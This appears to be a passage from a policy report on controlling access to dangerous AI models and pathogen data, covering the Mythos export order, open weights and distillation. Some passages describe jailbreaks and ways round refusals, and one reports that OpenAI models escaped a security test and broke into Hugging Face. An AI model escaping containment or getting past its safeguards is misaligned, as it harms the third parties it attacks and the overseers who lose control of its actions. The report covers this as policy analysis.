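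Campaigners for benefit-sharing often want more control over sequences. IT for Change's *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026), an open letter to WHO's member states, calls for every recipient of a sample or sequence to be identified and bound by contract, and cites advances in AI as a reason. The Third World Network, which mainly campaigns for fairer sharing, also signed the letter. Among governments, the Group for Equity, Russia and China have proposed restrictions on releasing high-risk data, according to Munoz Tellez's *Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

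The European Union has opposed compulsory registration. In *Call on the European Union to Stop Obstructing Equity in PABS Negotiations*, Third World Network accuses it of hypocrisy, because the average EU country shares about 90% of its sequence data only through GISAID, which requires users to register. The criticism is fair about registration. By July 2026, negotiators were open to having users sign a data access agreement, according to *PABS IGWG7 Debriefing of Informals* (2026).

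Benefit-sharing and security systems can both register users, but a benefit-sharing system is meant to get as many users as possible to sign and pay, while a security system must turn some away. If an American board decided whom to refuse, Indonesian scientists might need its approval to study functional data from an Indonesian virus. Similar concerns about foreign control made selective access to the H5N1 papers hard to defend. The Africa Group's Federated Model uses much the same technology as a secure research environment, but leaves control with the country or region that holds the data. Provider countries would find that more acceptable, though a malicious user could look for the country with the weakest checks.

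### What model developers owe to provider countries

Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID data. GISAID's terms do not require the developers of these models to share revenue. The terms ban passing on the data, but this does not obviously prevent developers from publishing a model trained on it. The Cali Fund asks AI companies to contribute money, but contributions are voluntary.

Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which campaigns on technology and biodiversity, thinks developers owe much more. Thomas argues in *AI's Large Looting Models* that companies are turning biodiversity into private digital assets and weakening the rules on consent and benefit-sharing. One of the main examples is Basecamp Research, which pays communities in the global South to collect samples for a database used to train AI. Thomas sees this as part of a new rush of biopiracy. But the communities get more from Basecamp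 than from a developer that downloads public sequences for free, and the payments show that companies will pay for well-documented data they can't get elsewhere.

Thomas also writes that existing training data comes mostly from a limited set of commercially valuable species, largely from the global North. If so, poorer countries have a weaker claim on today's general biological models than on a model trained mainly on Indonesian bird flu viruses, for example.

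A royalty for each sequence would face the tracing problem that Love describes. Developers also repeatedly fine-tune their models and adjust them using laboratory results, which makes it even harder to tell what any one sequence contributed. The exception is when a model has memorised a sequence, which drug developers try to prevent. Love's alternative is to attach duties to product sales, but a developer that only sold access to a model would then owe nothing.

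*Open access or open extraction*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, treats registration as essential to benefit-sharing. Registration could show that a developer had trained a model on a database, even if nobody could tell how much each country's sequences had contributed. That would be enough to charge the developer a share of its revenue and divide the money among provider countries, but not to work out a royalty for any one country.

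Many university models earn no money, so a charge on revenue would raise nothing from them. For these models, the most useful benefit may be access to the model itself. But under NTI's rules, scientists in a provider country might have to prove their legitimacy before using a high-risk model trained on their own country's viruses. A benefit-sharing contract could reduce this problem by guaranteeing named laboratories in that country hosted access to the model, if they passed the security checks.

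## Claude Mythos and the United States export order of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to release to the public because it was skilled at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations hosted access, but not the model's weights, so that they could repair their software before other developers had similar models. Over the following months companies and governments competed for permission to use Mythos models, and in June the American government cut off most of that use in a single evening.

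### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched the access programme of that name. One flaw had survived for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* considers this the more important ability, because it normally takes experts a long time and attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of known flaws.

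A head start helps defenders because they can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Just Security adds that this makes selective access unusually well suited to preventing cyberattacks, and that other dangers may need a different approach.

The 11 launch partners were mostly large American technology companies, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, but they also included the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners used the model through Anthropic's service or Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

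Just Security reports that, despite these limits, at least one group got unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors. That is a failure, but such an intruder can use the model only until somebody notices, whereas a stolen weights file would be usable indefinitely.

White House officials blocked Anthropic's proposal to expand the list of members from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. By 2 June the company had nevertheless added about 150 organisations, after what it described as weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members are in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated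 that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

By then, Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the best available tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one-thousandth of that number.

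### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic chose its partners, while its rival OpenAI invited defenders to apply through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the Glasswing launch, announced that the programme would expand to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI promised objective criteria, such as identity checks, and said it did not think anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

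OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how the models behave at three levels of access. GPT-5.5 refuses or offers safer help when an ordinary user asks it to write an attack based on a published flaw. For a verified defender, it writes the attack and a test program to run it against. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group with stricter checks, will also try the attack on a live system, for work the system's owner has authorised.

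OpenAI's approach is fairer to a small security team that no AI company has heard of. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. But an identity check doesn't establish what somebody will do with the model. Anthropic was also holding back its most capable model, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which anyone could use.

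### Governments asking a company for access

Central banks and finance ministries were among the first to worry about Mythos, since banks run on the kind of software it could attack. Germany's Bundesbank publicly called for European access. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held an emergency meeting with the central bank and told banks to share information about threats. In May a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access and should not count on getting future models early. Switzerland's financial regulator worried instead that making such models widely available without controls would endanger the financial system. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, who collected these reactions, points out that none of these institutions could compel an American company to give them access.

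A spokesperson for the European Commission said that once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, it would ensure access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to its own new model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Glasswing. But the two sides still had to agree on terms and a secure way to use Mythos, according to Agence Europe.

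Writers in developing countries objected to the whole arrangement. Tuhu Nugraha, a member of an Indonesian network on economics and regulation, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* that poorer countries have less time and information to prepare, because others test the models first, and that they have little say in which risks count as acceptable. Yadav advises countries that don't build such models to make sure they can switch suppliers, instead of trying to get onto an American company's list.

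Glasswing helps people outside it, because a hospital in Jakarta that uses a common web browser can install the same repairs as one in New York. That answers part of Nugraha's first complaint, but it does not help with software that only one country uses, such as a national tax or identity system, unless somebody with access to the model agrees to examine it. It also does not answer Nugraha's second complaint.

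### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks and other misuse. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

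Because the order named only the two new models, some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports this and adds that ENISA lost its access. ENISA more likely lost an offer of access, since it was still negotiating terms in early June and did not begin testing Mythos 5 until about September.

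Allies got no special treatment. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also had to open talks with the White House about a product it had been discussing with a company a few weeks earlier.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

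The government has given two reasons for the order. The first is that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5. Administration officials said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised this, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick instead cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models (Reuters, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

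Neither reason fits the order well. The jailbreak mattered for Fable 5, which anyone could use, but it can't explain restrictions on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately supplied with fewer safeguards to vetted partners. Fear of Chinese or Russian spies could justify controls on both models, but it is a weak reason to cut off British hospitals. Officials may have had unpublished evidence. They may also have chosen a worldwide ban because a spy can pose as a customer from a friendly country.

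Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on law and technical facts.

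Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can repeat the test. If the result is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, and was a poor reason for a ban by NTIA's test of marginal risk.

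### Security researchers' case against the order

Within two days Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals from companies such as Nvidia, Google and Sophos eventually signed it, according to Fortune (2026). They called it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without good reason while adversaries were advancing rapidly, citing Chinese AI models in particular. They also argued that the problem Amazon had found existed in other leading models, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports.

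In principle, an export order harms defence, because defenders obey it while attackers can use whatever else is available. It is less clear how much this order did so in practice. Both models had been out for only three days, some partners still had Mythos Preview, and Fable 5's safeguards already blocked a good deal of legitimate security work. A longer ban would have done more damage, but even a short one gives security teams reason to hesitate before relying on a model they could lose access to in an evening.

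### Is using a model an export?

American export law clearly covers sending someone a controlled technology, but applying it to people who only use a model on an American server was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked that power.

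Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the best argument for the order, which relies on distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. A foreign company that sends Fable 5 enough questions might therefore obtain part of the technology without seeing the weights. The essay responds that export rules already deal with a similar case. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as exporting the source code.

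That analogy is persuasive under the existing rules, though it doesn't show that distillation is harmless. The department would have a much stronger legal case for requiring licenses for foreign employees who handle the weights, because they have access to the technology itself.

The legal grounds were also strange, because the department applied a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to people from every country. On 18 June, members of Congress asked in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public as required. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

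On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide, as happened in the Dutch case over Fouchier's export licence.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained blocked, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes some sense, since officials can vet 100 organisations but not every Claude user.

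That day OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had shared the partners' details with officials, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI did this without an export order, so the government could influence who used a new model without having to defend its legal powers.

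Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. The department could bring the controls back if Anthropic didn't keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

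Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and reported that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 now also blocks harmless coding requests more often as a result. The company promised the government early access to major new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale might have prevented the June dispute, or at least given both sides specific points to debate. But the companies are writing it themselves, and a government could ignore the score.

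### Access rules since July

When the controls ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations. In August Anthropic gave more defenders access to the model's abilities through security companies' products, and set up a $35 million fund to provide free use for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, for defensive purposes only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that neither ENISA nor Britain's AI safety institute had received the newer version, 5.1. The British institute had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model.

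On 6 October Anthropic replaced its selective approach with three levels that security professionals can apply for. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Who it is for | Main checks | Target time for a decision | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators and individual researchers | Proof of identity or business registration; a description of the work | Two days | No default limit |
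| Red Team Access | Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses | Background checks on staff; evidence such as professional certificates or an accreditation | Two weeks, but currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Proof of permission to test such systems; review together with the US government | None | 25 |

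Every level includes Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply to use a kind of model that only about 50 organisations had in April. This is much closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but the programme's rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company.

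Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. New applicants for that level must pass a review involving the American government, so a request from an electricity company abroad could still depend on that government even though the export order is no longer in force. Anthropic says most infrastructure operators should need only the lowest level, which reduces the problem. The rules still applied in November to the latest version, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available only to vetted users.

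### Proposals for shared control

European politicians mostly responded to the June order by calling for their own AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who thought acting alone might give the United States more leverage at first but encourage allies to depend on it less.

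The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made the most ambitious proposal. At the G7 summit in France in June, they asked leaders to form an American-led coalition with binding safety rules and structured access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The coalition would also keep advanced chips from adversaries. The companies would gain from predictable rules that also bound their competitors, which is not in itself a reason to reject the proposal.

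The German Marshall Fund paper itself proposes a smaller step, a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they escalate. It argues that existing export-control groups are too slow for AI because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. It also points out that the United States cannot run effective controls alone, since countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Those countries would therefore have bargaining power.

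The European Commission is working with ENISA on a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The plan could make it easier for a developer to trust European agencies with a model, but would not oblige an American company to supply one.

Most developing countries would have no seat in a transatlantic group and no clear way to join an American-led coalition. Nugraha proposes a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement", in which they would share warnings about cyber risks and bargain together over the terms for using foreign AI. The movement could give small countries more influence, but its members would still be asking for access to models that other countries' companies control.

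## Export controls on model weights, open release and copying

The June 2026 order restricted models that customers used through Anthropic's servers. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights themselves.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

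The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the new control to the weights of advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, the calculations used to adjust the weights. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so the threshold is easier to apply than a test of what the finished model can do. But it measures computation better than danger, and most biological models would fall far below it.

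Open-weight models were exempt, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A closed model above the threshold could also be exempt if it was less capable than the best open one, so a company might have had to compare its model with open models to find out whether it needed a licence. National Law Review thought companies might find this comparison very difficult. Exempting these closed models made sense because there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a better one. It also meant that each advance in open models would have reduced what the rule covered.

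According to National Law Review, the rule could also cover weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on chips subject to US controls, a category that includes much of the advanced hardware in the world's data centres.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

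### What the law requires now

The United States therefore has no general export control written for model weights. The Commerce Department can still try to restrict particular models by letter, as it did in June. A court might limit that power because weights may count as speech under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech in case weights do count.

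The November rule instead restricts the computing power needed to make a model. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing a gap that let companies rent chips in a third country when they could not buy them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Indonesia. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate because chips are physical goods that few companies can make.

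China is moving towards controls on the models themselves. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

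The Xinhua journalists Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, give the ministry's account of how the draft would work:

- **Banned exports** would include AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code.
- **Restricted exports** would include technology that helps find software flaws. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would normally need a licence.
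- **Hosted access** through apps, websites or programming interfaces would not count as exporting the model.
- **Open-source release** would get an automatic licence, and technology that is already public would be exempt.

This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese distinction makes more technical sense because a developer can cut off a hosted user but cannot recover a file. The treatment of open release makes less sense, since a company might have to wait for a licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank but would get one automatically if it published the same weights for everyone. The government does at least learn from the automatic licence what a company is about to publish. Chinese officials have also considered going further. Reuters reported in July that they had talked to companies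 including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

The European Union has no equivalent of the withdrawn American export control on model weights. In 2024 the Commission was finishing a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls, according to the think tank CEPA. The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties on developers that supply models in Europe. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks even if they publish the weights, but they do not need government permission to publish.

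### What a developer loses by publishing weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, fix failed safeguards and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these options in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and concludes that open release permanently removes them. People can keep copies on private machines and pass them on, and nobody can know how many exist. A developer therefore could not destroy every copy of a published model in front of witnesses, as South Africa could with its smallpox fragments.

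Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this is one safeguard that remains after someone downloads an open-weight model. But users who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI's testers did not need to do so when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused their hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program functions from its finished code. They got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

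The size of the newest models provides some protection. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), so even a compressed copy would take up more than a terabyte and need specialised hardware to run well. Someone with only a laptop couldn't run it at home, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could, and smaller users can rent access to a copy from any company that hosts one.

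### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's tests, published in July 2026, are the most detailed public comparison of open and closed models on a dangerous ability. The testers gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February.

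AISI also ran the models against a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company.

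A full-length attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.5 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was less capable on the simulated network.

Other analysts have measured the gap between open and closed models in different ways. Epoch AI averaged the gap in general ability from January 2026 onwards. Barry looked at a newer Z.ai model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

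| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyberattack tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

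AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between closed models and the open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its own tests. Barry's figure does not show that the gap has since widened, because Barry and AISI used different tests. The general gap seems to be about three to four months, and the cyber gap somewhat longer. All these figures include only closed models that outsiders could test, and developers may have stronger models that they have not announced.

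AISI cautions that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest gains in hacking ability the institute had recorded. So its results do not show how quickly open models will make similar gains.

### Distillation

Even if a developer withholds its model's weights, a rival can copy some of what makes the model valuable by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. The rival needs only an ordinary customer's access, or many accounts if the developer limits each one. The copy may be weaker than the original, but the rival avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

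Moonshot became the main target of American complaints in July 2026, shortly after it announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused it of building an internal platform for covert, large-scale distillation of American models. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. On 8 September three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web.

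In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Developers everywhere do distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The United States objects to distilling a competitor's model in secret and against its terms of use. In October China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

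It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one cause among several. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two American sceptics. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks distillation's effect is overstated and is shrinking as training methods change.

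Ball's view deserves extra weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed that its rivals succeeded only by copying. The American agencies may have unpublished evidence of the scale of the copying. But even proof that a company sent millions of questions to a rival's model would not show how good its own model would have been without the answers. Models withheld from the public could offer a partial test. If open models quickly match the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, a model few outsiders could have distilled directly, then distillation probably matters less than the American government thinks.

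### The case for open weights

Some research requires access to a model's weights. AISI, which warns about the dangers of open release, has a team whose safety work depends partly on this access. Users can also keep the same version of an open model for years, even if its developer changes or retires it.

The best example of open weights helping defenders is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the investigators had to submit real attack commands and the developers could not distinguish them from attackers. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending sensitive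 data to anyone else.

Verifying defenders faster would have solved part of this problem, and AI companies have since made it easier for security teams to apply. But defenders would still have had to send confidential records to another company during an emergency.

The argument for open release that matters most to governments is probably independence from foreign suppliers. The day after the June export order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from Alibaba, according to Lawfare. An essay in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build an advanced model from scratch. It argues that if the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese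 models, and China's progress would probably not slow.

This independence extends only to the models a ministry has already downloaded. Nobody can switch off those copies, but the ministry has no right to the next version. Access to that depends on companies such as Z.ai continuing to publish their models and the Chinese government continuing to let them.

Releasing a model's weights can also help a company commercially. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power. By releasing the weights, Moonshot could let other companies serve the customers it could not.

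### The case against open weights

The main argument against open release is that mistakes are permanent. A developer has to judge a model's dangers before publishing it, but users keep discovering new abilities for months afterwards by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to better tools. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can restrict it the same day, but the developer of an open model can't recall the copies, so the only remedy is to protect everything people might use the model to attack.

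Uren expects that open models will soon be capable of the kind of attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face, and that somebody will remove their safeguards. Defenders can use the same models, but an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and a hospital or water company may take months to install a patch. This argument is strongest for the first open model to cross a new capability threshold, and weaker for models no better than those people can already download.

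Ball also argues on economic grounds that a world dominated by open weights would lead to "full AI communism". The fear is that nobody will pay for expensive research if the results are soon free. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers will keep paying for the most advanced abilities if they value them, and that if they switch to free models, the advantage was not worth its price. This answers the general claim, but not the narrower complaint that some free models may owe part of their quality to the research they undercut.

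An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position between these camps. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This seems right for risks that a developer can reduce before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It helps less with hacking, because attackers use mostly the same skills as good programmers.

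### What has changed since NTIA's report

When NTIA examined open weights in July 2024, it advised the American government not to restrict them yet, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. Llama models from Meta, an American company, were then among the strongest that anyone could download, so NTIA could treat the issue largely as a question of what American companies should be free to publish.

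The strongest open models now come from China, so an American ban on publishing would not remove them, and a ban on using them would mainly affect people who obey American law. The evidence on risk is also much better than in 2024, when the danger from hacking was largely a forecast. AISI has since measured open models carrying out long stretches of a simulated attack. NTIA's test of marginal risk still applies, but its result can now change within months.

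### How soon a substitute appears

These measurements suggest that an open model will match a withheld one in roughly three to seven months. Mythos Preview became available to its first partners on 7 April 2026. At AISI's rate, open models would have reached the same level between August and early November, though the size of Mythos Preview's jump in capability makes that projection uncertain.

Customers who lose access to a model do not have to wait for it to return if they can accept a slightly worse one. Those who lost Fable 5 in June could download GLM-5.2 the next day. On AISI's short tasks, it was only about four months behind. Indonesia, by contrast, could withhold its flu viruses for years because the viruses spreading there had no equivalent elsewhere. The negotiations that followed took more than four years, long enough for open models to overtake a withheld model several times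 over.

A developer that keeps producing better models can still stay ahead, because by the time others match one of its models, it has already built a better one. Indonesia's position was similar in one respect, because foreign laboratories already had its viruses from 2005 and 2006 but lacked the current ones. But a government or company with one powerful model and no successor has only a few months to bargain over access or to repair the software that the model could be used to attack.

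The lag could also grow. It depends heavily on a few Chinese companies that publish their best work, and both Washington and Beijing have considered stopping them. Uren suspects that the period of frequent, highly capable open releases is ending. If so, a withheld model would keep its value for longer, and countries that rely on free substitutes would have fewer to choose from.

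## Proposals to share the benefits of AI between countries

A country that builds no advanced AI models depends on what foreign companies publish or sell, and foreign governments can interrupt that supply. Proposals for more dependable access are usually called AI benefit-sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines this as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits.

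Unlike the countries that supply flu viruses, most countries that would receive AI benefits have little to bargain with, so those providing the benefits need another reason to share them. Dennis and colleagues identify three reasons given in the debate. Sharing could speed up economic growth in poorer countries. It could also help those countries develop and regulate technology for themselves, which they call technological self-determination. Finally, it could serve the foreign policy of the states that host the leading developers, mainly the United States and China.

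### Inputs, access and money

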